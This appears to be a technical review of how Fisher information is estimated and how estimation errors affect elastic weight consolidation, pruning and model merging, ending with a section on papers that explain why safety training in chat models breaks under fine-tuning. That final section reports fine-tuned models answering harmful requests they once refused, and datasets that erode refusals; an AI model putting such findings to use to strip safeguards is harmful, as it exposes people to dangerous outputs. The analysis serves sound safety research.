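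Sampling the labels from the model removes the problem. For any input, the slopes average to zero over these labels because the probabilities always add up to 1. The cross terms therefore average to zero at any weights, and dividing the squared sum by b gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and adds that the estimate becomes biased if the given labels replace the sampled ones. A developer can get the speed of mini-batches without the bias, but the estimate is noisier. With 12,000 inputs in batches of 128, the average is over only 94 squares. If the batch gradients are roughly normal, the typical error is √(2/94), or about 15%.

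In van de Ven's tests, computing the exact Fisher on 500 inputs took the same time as using the mini-batch shortcut, so speed is a poor reason to use the shortcut for classifiers with few classes.

### The record that Adam keeps

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, already stores a number for each weight that resembles a Fisher score. At step t it updates a running average

v(t) = β₂ v(t − 1) + (1 − β₂) ḡ(t)²

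where ḡ(t) is the average gradient of the current mini-batch and β₂ is usually 0.999. Li and colleagues propose using this record as the importance score and call it the "Squisher". Loading it took them less than a second, while computing a Fisher diagonal took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, depending on the application.

The record has the errors of both the empirical Fisher and the mini-batch shortcut, and it also mixes in gradients from earlier weights. With β₂ at 0.999, about 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 steps. (Li and colleagues give 10,000, which would require a β₂ of 0.9999.)

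Two practical limits matter more for safety work. Developers who release a model seldom release the optimiser's record. The record also covers whatever data the model trained on, so an investigator cannot choose inputs to get scores for refusals.

### Tokens, answers and sequences

In a language model, sampling single tokens takes less compute than sampling whole answers. For each text in the data set, the code runs one forward pass, samples a token at each position to use as the label without adding it to the context, and runs one backward pass. Whole answers take longer because the model must generate them one token at a time, but the scores are then computed on text that the model would produce.

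Either way, the labels must be sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. Chat products often sample at a low temperature or exclude unlikely tokens. When a model is confident, unlikely labels contribute most of the Fisher, so these settings would make the importance scores much too small.

A developer must also choose between squaring each token's gradient and squaring the gradient of the whole sequence. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the sequence gradient is a sum of token gradients, and squaring it creates cross terms, as in a mini-batch. If the model generated the tokens, these terms average to zero, because each token's gradient averages to zero given the text before it. The squared sequence gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the sum of the token-level entries. If the tokens come from the data set, the cross terms remain,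 and the batch formula doesn't give their size because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

Text length can also distort the scores. Let m be the typical squared slope for one token, and suppose the cross terms vanish. If the code averages the loss over a text's T tokens before squaring the slope, the text contributes about m/T. A 20-token refusal then counts ten times as much as a 200-token answer. If the code sums the loss instead, the answer counts ten times as much as the refusal. Adjusting the penalty's strength can't correct this in a data set of mixed lengths.

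### How noisy is one label per input?

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single run. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, split the variance of a diagonal entry into two parts. With N inputs and one sampled label each,

variance = (1/N) × (variance of the exact entry between inputs) + (1/N) × (average variance due to the labels)

The exact Fisher on a subset has only the variance between inputs, though with a smaller N. For regression with squared error, the label variance for one input is twice the square of that input's exact entry. If all inputs have the same entry, using 1,000 inputs with one sampled label each gives a typical error of √(2/1000), or 4.5%, which is accurate enough for almost any use.

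Crude estimates work less well in classification. As Soen and Sun observe, the label variance disappears in absolute terms as the model's predictions become certain. But the Fisher shrinks too, and an importance score needs a small relative error. In the two-class model of the previous section, with an input of 1, the label variance is p(1 − p)(2p − 1)² and the true Fisher is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the square of the Fisher gives a relative variance of (2p − 1)²/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

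| Model's probability p | Typical error with 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 710 |
| 0.99 | 31% | 9,700 |
| 0.999 | 100% | 99,700 |

The noise makes the estimate too small more often than too large. At p = 0.999, a run with 500 inputs has a 61% chance of never drawing the unlikely label. Every sampled label then matches the model's top prediction, and the estimate is a thousand times too small. It is identical to the empirical Fisher for a data set in which every label agrees with the model. Wu and colleagues expect sampled labels in well-trained networks to increasingly match the given ones, so that the sampled-label Fisher takes on the empirical Fisher's faults. *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by Soen and Sun, reports that labels drawn from a trained digit classifier varied very little.

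With two classes, the exact sum over labels takes only one more gradient per input and has no label noise. A language model's vocabulary is too large for this sum, but sampling labels works better on ordinary text than on stock refusals, because each document supplies hundreds of draws and the tokens that the model is unsure of dominate the total. With 200 refusals of 50 tokens each, and every token at a probability of 0.999, the sampled estimate would typically be off by about 32% even if each token counted as a separate draw.

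Soen and Sun also study a second unbiased estimator, which averages the second derivatives of the loss over sampled labels. It has no label noise in a linear output layer, because the second derivatives there don't depend on the label. But it takes a lot of computation for earlier layers, can give negative scores, and doesn't work for networks built from ReLUs, a common unit whose slope changes abruptly at zero. In a four-layer digit classifier, squared gradients were less noisy than second derivatives in the first three layers, but they were noisiest in the last. Soen and Sun therefore recommend choosing the estimator separately for each layer.

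### How well do the crude versions perform?

Given all these errors, one might expect the cruder estimators to fail often. Li and colleagues tested the crudest of them, Adam's record, in six settings. One was EWC. The other five were:

- Fisher merging, which combines several fine-tuned models by averaging each weight in proportion to its Fisher score in each model. They merged eight versions of the language model T5.
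- A related merging method that also uses the scores of the original model, applied to versions of the language model RoBERTa.
- Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, on an image classifier called VGG-13.
- FISH Mask, which keeps the fine-tuned values of the highest-scoring weights and resets the rest, on the language model BERT.
- Task embedding, which turns the scores into a description of a task and uses it to predict which other task would be the most useful to train on first.

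The first four rows below show accuracy or a similar test score in percent. The last row shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a method always ranks the best task first.

| Application | Computed Fisher | Adam's record | Baseline without a Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher merging | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain average) |
| Related merging method | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain average) |
| Pruning 75% of weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random) |
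| FISH Mask | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random) |
| Task embedding, classification and regression | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 (size of data set) |

Adam's record of squared gradients did about as well as the computed Fisher. But Li and colleagues state that their computed "Fisher" is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. The study compares two versions of the empirical Fisher, so it doesn't show whether the true Fisher would have done better than both.

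Some of the comparisons also have little power to detect a difference. In the second merging test, a plain average came within 0.12 points of either method, so a better Fisher had little room to improve the result. The results of Fisher merging also varied widely. When Li and colleagues merged the best checkpoint of each model instead of the last, the order reversed, and the computed Fisher scored 59.0 to 55.1 for Adam's record. On one of the eight data sets, the computed Fisher scored 12.6, compared with 45.1 for the plain average. In task embedding, Adam's record had the lower reciprocal rank when the candidates included tasks of every kind.

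The baseline for pruning was weak too, since random pruning is easy to beat. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and needs no Fisher, is a harder baseline. *WoodFisher* compared it with diagonal Fisher pruning on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The diagonal method scores each weight by ½Fᵢᵢθᵢ², the estimated rise in loss from setting weight i to zero. It did worse than magnitude pruning once more than 30% of the weights were gone, even with a Fisher estimated from 16,000 images. The paper's own method, which uses the empirical Fisher but keeps the interactions between weights in a layer, beat the best form of magnitude pruning by about 5 points at 70% sparsity and 10 points at 80%. Discarding these interactions can therefore make pruning much worse, even when a method that keeps them works well with the same kind of labels.

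*WoodFisher* also tested the effect of changing only the source of the labels, which Li and colleagues' study did not. It pruned ResNet-50, a larger image classifier with 25.5 million weights, without retraining it afterward.

| Weights removed | Accuracy, given labels | Accuracy, sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.10% | 76.16% |
| 40% | 75.22% | 75.31% |
| 60% | 69.21% | 69.29% |
| 70% | 48.35% | 48.74% |
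| 80% | 5.48% | 5.77% |

Sampled labels did better at every level, but by less than half a point. Both versions used 240 gradients, each averaged over 100 images, so the mini-batch shortcut did no obvious harm either.

This is good evidence that the labels hardly matter for pruning a network like this one. How far it extends depends on how closely the network fits its data. Kunstner and colleagues warn that the empirical Fisher vanishes as the residuals do. *WoodFisher* replies that the gradients of individual examples did not vanish in its experiments. That is plausible for ResNet-50, which misclassifies almost a quarter of test images, but less plausible for a model that has memorised a few thousand fine-tuning examples. *WoodFisher* also replies that a few hundred examples were enough for a good estimate, but the objection was about the amount of training data, not the number of examples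 used in the estimate.

Crude labels did much worse when Wu and colleagues trained T5 by inverting the matrix with almost no damping. They used prompt tuning and LoRA, which adjust only a small number of weights, and averaged the scores over seven language tasks.

| Matrix used in training | Prompt tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 48.1 | 63.1 |
| Sampled-label Fisher | 69.7 | 76.5 |
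| Improved empirical Fisher | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| None (plain gradient descent) | 67.4 | 77.3 |

Wu and colleagues' improved version of the empirical Fisher divides out the size of each example's gradient at the network's outputs. It uses the given labels and adds almost no computation, so it is a better option than the plain empirical Fisher for a developer who cannot sample labels. Wu and colleagues also suggest using it in WoodFisher, but they did not test that.

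### Scale, ranking and gradient noise

Many errors change only the scale of the scores, which partly explains these mixed results. *WoodFisher* finds that the empirical Fisher and the Hessian differ mainly in scale, and argues that this is harmless if the application ignores scale or has a coefficient to adjust. In Li and colleagues' study, multiplying every score by the same number would have changed the results only for EWC, which has a coefficient that developers tune anyway. Tuning that coefficient can cancel the factor of b that comes from squaring mini-batch gradients near a minimum.

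It can't correct for an error that differs between weights or between models. Suppose a developer merges two models that are alike except that one gives the right labels a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.9. For a weight with the same input in both, the true Fisher scores are 0.0099 and 0.09, so the second model supplies 90% of the merged value. The empirical Fisher scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, which raises its share to 99%. Both methods give more influence to the model that fits its data less well, but the empirical Fisher does so much more strongly.

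Many applications also need only a rough ranking. Pruning and FISH Mask sort the weights into two groups, so an error matters only if it moves a weight across the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over six orders of magnitude, and each is wrong by up to a factor of three, only the weights within a factor of three of the cut-off can change sides, which is about one in six. Misplacing these weights also does the least harm, because their scores are close to the cut-off.

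Retraining makes the ranking matter even less. When *WoodFisher* pruned ResNet-50 gradually, training between steps, the network's accuracy at 90% sparsity was 75.21%, against 75.15% for magnitude pruning. But the ranking still matters for a claim that particular weights produce a behaviour, because that claim depends on which weights the ranking selects.

A third explanation is that the empirical Fisher measures something useful in its own right. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the empirical Fisher is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. A large diagonal entry means that examples push that weight strongly in opposite directions. An optimiser can take smaller steps where the gradient is unreliable, and this would help even if the matrix did not resemble the curvature.

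*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (Paka-Hegde, 2026) compared Adam's steps with the natural gradient on four toy problems. In a network of 692 weights, Adam's steps were very far from the natural gradient, yet Adam reached the lowest training loss of all the methods. The experiment is tiny, and Adam also differs from natural gradient descent in using momentum and the square root of its running average of squared gradients. Still, the result suggests that Adam's success as an optimiser is weak evidence that this average is a good estimate of the Fisher.

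There is less reason to think that gradient noise helps with importance scores. A developer who wants to preserve a behaviour needs to know how much the outputs will change when a weight changes, and Thomas and colleagues' mean-estimation example shows that noise can be a very poor guide to that. If noise in the given labels carried extra information about importance, the empirical Fisher should have beaten the sampled-label version in *WoodFisher*'s comparison, but it did not at any level of pruning.

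## How much does the estimate matter for elastic weight consolidation?

In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the size of the importance scores matters as well as their ranking, unless developers tune the penalty's strength to compensate. In the published experiments, the harm from a poor estimate depends largely on whether the experimenters did this tuning.

### The penalty and its two justifications

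When a network that has learned task A trains on task B alone, it usually loses much of its skill at A, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed to limit this by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ* holds the weights at the end of task A, Fᵢᵢ is the Fisher diagonal computed on task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each penalty term acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, with Fᵢᵢ as the stiffness.

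One justification for EWC is that the stiffest springs hold the weights that most affect the network's outputs on task A. This works only if a good solution for task B lies close to θ*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect this because a large network can reach the same performance with many different settings of its weights. They tested the idea on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With equally stiff springs on every weight, the network forgot less of task A but could not learn task B properly. With EWC, it learned task B while retaining its performance on task A.

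The other justification is Bayesian. If the weights are uncertain quantities, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B, and the second contains everything the network learned from A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(θ | A) by a normal distribution centred on θ*, with the Fisher diagonal as its precision (the inverse of the variance). The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, which gives the penalty above.

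This derivation also implies a value for λ. Each example from A adds its own curvature, so if F is an average over N_A examples, the precision for weight i is N_A Fᵢᵢ. If the loss on B is an average over N_B examples, λ should be N_A/N_B, which is 1 when the two tasks are the same size. In practice, developers tune λ instead.

The sensitivity argument justifies using the true Fisher, and the Bayesian argument the Hessian of the loss on A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher for three properties: it equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it needs only first derivatives, and it is never negative. The empirical Fisher keeps the last two properties but in general lacks the first, so neither argument justifies using it unless the model's probabilities match the label frequencies in the data.

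### What did the inventors of EWC compute?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the Fisher "easy to calculate" but do not say how they calculated it, and van de Ven notes that they released no official code. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias say they learned that Kirkpatrick's team used the "true Fisher". However, the paper's formula for it uses the most probable label under the model, while the definition requires an average over all labels or a label sampled from the model.

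The difference is large for a confident model. In the two-class example with p = 0.99, using the most likely label makes the score 99 times too small, while using the empirical Fisher makes it about ten times too large if 90% of the labels agree with the model. Van de Ven and Tolias list sampled labels and given labels as alternatives and say the choice made little difference to their results.

Later users of EWC mostly moved further from the definition of the Fisher. Van de Ven reports that Chaudhry and colleagues recommended the empirical Fisher because the true Fisher takes too much computation and the two should match at a good optimum. Popular libraries use the batched empirical Fisher, the mini-batch shortcut described earlier.

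### Five estimators, each with its best penalty strength

Van de Ven also used the timed experiments on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 to measure how well EWC preserves accuracy on the five tasks with each estimator. A small fully connected network learned to classify the digits, and a reduced ResNet-18 without pretraining learned to classify the photographs. Each task had its own output layer, and the network always received the task's identity. For each estimator, van de Ven tried a wide range of λ values and reported the best result. The figures below are the final network's test accuracy in percent, averaged over all five tasks and 30 random seeds, with standard errors.

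| Estimator | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all inputs | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 |
| Exact, 500 inputs | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 |
| Given labels (empirical Fisher) | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 |
| Squared mini-batch gradients | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 |
| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 |

On Split MNIST the choice of estimator made no visible difference. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact Fisher did best, beating the empirical Fisher by 1.63 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.0, so the gap is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold of about 2 standard errors. A seed-by-seed comparison could be more sensitive if every estimator used the same 30 seeds. Van de Ven describes the exact Fisher's advantage as substantial, which is more confident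 than these standard errors justify.

The estimator that uses sampled labels scored only 0.49 points higher than the one that uses given labels, less than half the standard error of that difference, and van de Ven calls the result inconclusive. This is the comparison that isolates the effect of the label source, because the two estimators are otherwise identical.

Even if all these gaps are real, they are small compared with the benefit of using a penalty at all. The exact Fisher raised accuracy by 15.4 points over training without a penalty, and the empirical Fisher raised it by 13.8 points, about 90% as much. The batched version did no worse than the ordinary empirical Fisher.

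### The penalty strength moves by orders of magnitude

Tuning λ hides a much larger difference in the scale of the scores. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact Fisher did. In the two-class example at p = 0.99, using the given labels shrinks the scores 99-fold if all the labels are correct. Averaging the gradients over a batch of 128 before squaring can shrink them up to another 128-fold. Restoring the intended penalty could then require a λ almost 13,000 times larger.

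van de Ven therefore warns researchers against copying the best λ from another paper, and asks them to describe how they compute the Fisher. A mistake here can make EWC look useless. Several earlier papers had reported that EWC performed poorly on Split MNIST even when the network knew which task it faced. van de Ven and Tolias got 98.6%, against 87.2% without a penalty, and attribute the difference to having searched a much wider range of λ. The best values were several orders of magnitude above the usual ones. Their explanation is that telling two digits apart is easy, so the gradients at the end of training, and the Fisher scores with them, are tiny.

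Li and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they used Adam's record of squared gradients in EWC. The figures are accuracies in percent over five runs.

| Benchmark | Empirical Fisher | Adam's record, λ rescaled | Adam's record, λ not rescaled | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 98.85 | 95.93 |
| Permuted MNIST (shuffled pixels) | 94.55 | 94.47 | 92.05 | 78.17 |
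| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.53 | 61.82 |

Li and colleagues write that Adam's record of squared gradients did slightly better on all three benchmarks, but in their tables it did slightly worse on each, by at most a point. On Split CIFAR-100, using Adam's record without adjusting λ removed the whole benefit of the penalty. The rescaling that worked best was to multiply by the number of training examples, but they have no formal justification for this rule.

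Adam's record of squared gradients did much worse than no penalty in one harder test, where the network had to identify both the digit and the pixel shuffling on Permuted MNIST. Accuracy was 48.3% with the empirical Fisher, 46.7% with no penalty and 29.6% with Adam's record.

Tuning λ also requires a way to measure how much of the old behaviour has survived. A developer with a good test of refusals, for example, can correct an error in scale, but one who uses a library's default λ cannot know how strong the penalty is.

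### Do the scores vanish on confident examples?

EWC does much worse when the network must also identify which task an input belongs to. On Split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias trained a network on the ten digits two at a time, then tested it on choosing among all ten. EWC scored 20.0%, about the same as training with no penalty and roughly what a network would score by classifying only the last two digits correctly. Training on all the data together gave 97.9%.

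Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame the importance scores for failures of this kind. They look at the weights of the last layer, which multiply the features h to give each class k a raw score (a logit) z_k. For those weights, EWC's importance is the average of

(p_k − y_k)² h²

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These scores vanish when the network is confident and right, so EWC gives almost no protection to what the network has learned best.

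Liu and Chang attribute this to the Fisher information itself, but y_k in the formula is the label in the data, so they are describing the empirical Fisher. They justify the substitution by assuming that the weights are close to a local optimum, which is not enough to make the empirical and true Fisher equal. With the true Fisher, (p_k − y_k)² would become p_k(1 − p_k), which would reduce the problem but not remove it. They did not test the true Fisher, so their experiments don't show how much it would help.

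They also criticise a rival method, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which needs no labels. MAS scores a weight by how strongly it affects the length of the vector of raw scores. For the last layer, the importance is

(|z_k| / ‖z‖) |h|

The importance that Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) assigns does not vanish on confident examples, but MAS also gives high importance to the weights of a class with a large negative raw score. Such a class has almost no chance of being the answer, and moderate changes in its score hardly affect the prediction, so protecting its weights takes up capacity that the network could have used for new tasks.

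The two methods may differ less than this suggests. In *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2022) uses theory and experiments to show that MAS approximates the square root of the Fisher. Taking the square root shrinks the ratios between scores, so a weight with a hundredth of another weight's Fisher score would get a tenth of that weight's protection. This fits the observations that, under MAS, confident examples keep more of their importance and the scores are spread more evenly over the weights.

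### Reversing the logits

To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of every raw score before computing the importance. The softmax then assigns a probability close to 0 to the class the network favours. This probability differs from the label by almost 1, so the gradient is large exactly where the network is confident and right. The reversal applies only to the importance calculation, and training continues as usual.

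With two classes, reversing the raw scores (logits) swaps the two probabilities, so logit reversal computes the squared gradient for the wrong label. The true Fisher also includes this term but multiplies it by the wrong label's probability, 1 − p, a factor that logit reversal omits. The scores below are for the two-class example with an input of 1 and every label right.

| Model's probability p | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher | Logit reversal |
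|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

At p = 0.99, logit reversal gives a score 99 times as large as the true Fisher. Its score rises with confidence while the Fisher falls, so it is a heuristic rather than an estimate of the Fisher. It may still suit EWC, because training on a new task can move the weights far, and the Fisher understates how much large changes damage confident predictions.

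Logit reversal can also repeat the fault that Liu and Chang find in MAS. They argue that the wrong classes contribute little because their reversed probabilities stay small, but these probabilities must add up to almost 1 when the correct class has almost none. If three classes have raw scores of 5, 0 and −5, the third has a probability of 0.993 after the reversal, so its weights get almost as much protection as those of the first. The effect was milder in Liu and Chang's measurements. For images of one class, the most protected wrong class among the five they list got 27% of the correct class's importance with logit reversal, and 71% with MAS.

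The benchmark gains are large. Liu and Chang trained a ResNet-18 on a series of tasks, each adding new classes, without storing old examples. They tested it on all the classes it had seen so far. In the tests below, the network first learned 50 or 100 classes, then the rest in ten steps. The figures are final accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs. "Online EWC" keeps one running penalty for all the old tasks.

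| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.53 | 5.76 | 7.00 |
| Online EWC | 26.36 | 16.12 | 20.03 |
| MAS | 29.09 | 13.72 | 15.32 |
| EWC with logit reversal | 44.88 | 58.94 | 31.43 |

The 53-point gain on ImageNet-Subset is the largest in the paper. Freezing the network after the first stage can't alone explain it, since the first 50 classes are only half of the total. The gains were smaller when all the tasks were the same size. With 20 equal tasks on ImageNet-Subset, accuracy rose from 5.28% to 17.17%.

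Logit reversal also helped when a model that answers questions about images was trained on four data sets in turn. With ordinary EWC, the model had by the end lost 91% of what it had gained on the second data set, which tests whether a statement fits a pair of photographs. With logit reversal it lost 27%, and it learned the last data set equally well either way.

It is less clear that better importance scores produced these gains, because the baseline seems to perform almost as if it had no penalty. The last step on ImageNet-Subset added five of the 100 classes, and EWC's accuracy was 5.76%. In all six versions of that test, EWC's final accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the last task's share of the classes, as it would be if the network had forgotten nearly everything else.

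A λ that is far too small would produce this pattern, and Liu and Chang's measurements of importance also suggest this explanation. For images of one class, the total importance of the correct class's weights was 0.219 with EWC and 41.38 with logit reversal, which is 189 times as high. The correct class's share of the total over the five classes listed differed much less, at 56% with EWC and 62% with logit reversal. So in this example the reversal mostly changed the scale, which a larger λ would also do. The paper includes a sweep of λ from 1,000 to 50,000 for logit reversal but none for ordinary EWC.

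Liu and Chang's code squares the gradient of a whole mini-batch, which probably widens the gap. Gradients of the ordinary loss mostly cancel within a batch, but gradients of the reversed loss tend to add up because the trained network is far from a minimum of that loss.

Ordinary EWC might have done poorly even with a larger λ, though. Van de Ven and Tolias searched widely for the best λ and still got only 20% accuracy when the network had to choose among all ten digits. Trying the same range of λ with the exact Fisher, the empirical Fisher and logit reversal on Liu and Chang's benchmarks would separate the effect of the estimates' scale from the effect of how they rank parameters.

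### A penalty that vanished in a regression model

For regression with squared error, the true Fisher completely solves the vanishing problem because it does not depend on the residuals. Lim and See (2026) encountered this problem with the empirical Fisher in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*. Their network predicts a battery's state of health, which is its present capacity as a fraction of the original. In one experiment, they trained it on three manufacturing batches in turn, using EWC to protect what it had learned from earlier batches.

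In one paper, the EWC penalty was only about 10⁻⁴ of the loss on the new data when the scores were computed after training had converged. The paper concludes that the Fisher must be computed before convergence. But its formula averages squared mini-batch gradients of the loss, so it is a batched empirical Fisher, and the penalty weight λ was fixed at 0.4. If a typical prediction is off by 0.01, the squared residual is 0.0001, and the empirical Fisher is about 10,000 times smaller than the true Fisher. Averaging gradients within each mini-batch before squaring them reduces it further.

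Their solution was to compute the scores at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large. Training on each batch stopped after 18 to 20 passes, so these scores describe different weights from the ones the penalty holds in place. Using the true Fisher at the final weights would avoid this mismatch, and a larger λ would at least correct the penalty's scale.

The small ratio could mean that the penalty was inactive, or that it was strong enough to hold the weights almost still, which also keeps the penalty's value small. Training with λ set to zero would distinguish the two cases, but Lim and See report no such run. With the early scores, the error on the first manufacturing batch still rose from 0.004 to 0.013 by the end of the sequence, and without that comparison we can't tell whether EWC slowed the forgetting.

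### When the diagonal discards most of the matrix

All the versions of EWC above keep only the diagonal of the Fisher, and for some networks this loses more than a poor choice of labels does. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. They trained one small enough to compute the full empirical Fisher and found that the diagonal had a relative error close to 1, about as bad as replacing the whole matrix with zeros. At most noise levels the gradients of different examples pointed in nearly the same direction, so they replaced the diagonal with a single direction, the mean gradient μ, and penalised (μᵀ(θ − θ*))².

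The experiments tested both penalties on ImageNet-1k, split into 20 tasks of 50 classes each. To help the network keep its old skills, it was also trained to match an earlier version of itself on images it had generated, a method called replay. Scores are Fréchet Inception Distances, which measure how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Average distance after the last task | Average rise since each task was learned |
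|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 69.0 ± 2.2 | 46.2 ± 12.9 |
| Replay and diagonal EWC | 73.8 ± 2.8 | 25.8 ± 9.4 |
| Replay and single-direction EWC | 48.5 ± 1.9 | 15.2 ± 4.8 |

The diagonal penalty reduced forgetting but gave slightly worse images overall than replay alone, while the single-direction penalty improved both. Neither penalty worked well without replay. Wang and colleagues give one penalty strength, 15,000, so a difference in scale between the two matrices may explain part of the gap between the penalties' results. Their single direction comes from the empirical Fisher and would disappear at an exact minimum of the loss, where the mean gradient is zero. The true Fisher of such a network may have no single dominant direction.

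## What do Fisher measurements show about why safety training is fragile?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model, on refusals until it gave no unsafe answers on their benchmark. After further training on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, it gave unsafe answers to 59.6% of the requests. The figure stayed above 50% even when they picked examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety training.

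Other abilities declined less. Accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in a model trained on them. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, the safety-trained model fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. That drop is about 40% of the model's margin over guessing, though the paper calls the loss of general ability mild.

Several recent papers use Fisher matrices to explain why safety training is fragile, or to try to make it less fragile. The explanations are that refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, and that safety training leaves the model in a flat region of the loss landscape, which harmless fine-tuning makes sharp again. Both may be true, but an empirical Fisher can also show a few dominant directions because the refusals have similar wording, and flattening because the model now assigns them higher probability.

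### The matrix in the theory and the matrix in the code

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* measures an alignment skill by the average log-probability the model gives ideal responses. It assumes that the model's probabilities match the distribution of ideal responses exactly. The loss of skill after a small change d in the weights is then the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is approximately ½dᵀFd, where F is the true Fisher. Under the same assumption, an empirical Fisher computed from enough data would work equally well.

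The experiments are unlikely to meet this condition, because they use gradients on 100 safe completions that the tested models did not write. The completions come from BeaverTails, a public safety data set. An appendix relaxes the condition, requiring only that every small parameter change d reduces the skill by at least ½dᵀFd, up to a cubic error. That still rules out any first-order improvement, so the average gradient on the alignment data must be zero. Averaging the gradients on the 100 completions would give a rough check of this.

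Guo and colleagues also start from the true Fisher, defined on the aligned model's own replies to harmful prompts. But in their experiments, they compute a separate empirical Fisher for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pairs come from the safety training data, so the aligned model had already trained on refusals like these, and probably on these exact texts.

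The defences mostly use LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside the frozen original weights. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) proposes AlignGuard-LoRA, which restricts movement along "alignment-critical" directions. The paper defines the true Fisher but computes an empirical Fisher from mini-batch gradients of the loss on the new task. If the new task is summarisation, the labels are its summaries, and the matrix is computed without any refusals. Its leading directions are those in which the gradients on the new task's examples are largest.

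In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use 500 given answers as safety data, including both refusals of harmful prompts and helpful replies to benign ones. They acknowledge that the empirical Fisher is biased and respond by checking how their results change with the number of examples. However, adding examples reduces noise without removing the bias.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the inverse Hessian with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that takes small steps and records how the gradient changes. It uses no Fisher matrix, and the Hessian is defined using the labels in the data, so the method avoids the empirical Fisher's error.

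| Work | Matrix in the theory | Matrix in the experiments | Whose answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher after random projection | 100 given safe completions | Safety data |
| Guo and colleagues | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher for each weight matrix | 100 refusals by GPT-4o | Safety data |
| Das and colleagues | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher from mini-batches | Labels of the new task | New task |
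| Guo, Wu and Yiu | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher of LoRA weights | 500 given refusals and helpful replies | Safety data |
| Bach and colleagues | Hessian | L-BFGS estimate of the inverse Hessian | Given text | Fine-tuning data and harmful data |

### An overlap score that works for full fine-tuning and fails for LoRA

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predicts damage with an overlap score, dᵀF̃d, where d is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. A high score means the weights moved along directions that the safe completions are sensitive to. To make the score practical to compute, the code first compresses the gradients and d to 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix.

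The experiment fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven data sets. A judge model then rated their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5 (most harmful). Under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, data sets of risky financial advice and bad medical advice had overlap scores similar to those of an openly harmful data set. Benign data sets had much lower overlap scores.

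The paper reports one exception, a set of 100 instruction-following examples that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. The set raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, about as much as the bad advice did, but its overlap score was similar to a benign set's.

The paper's results include a second miss. Full fine-tuning on a set of school mathematics problems, which belongs to the benign group with low overlap, raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, which is 80% of the rise that openly harmful data caused.

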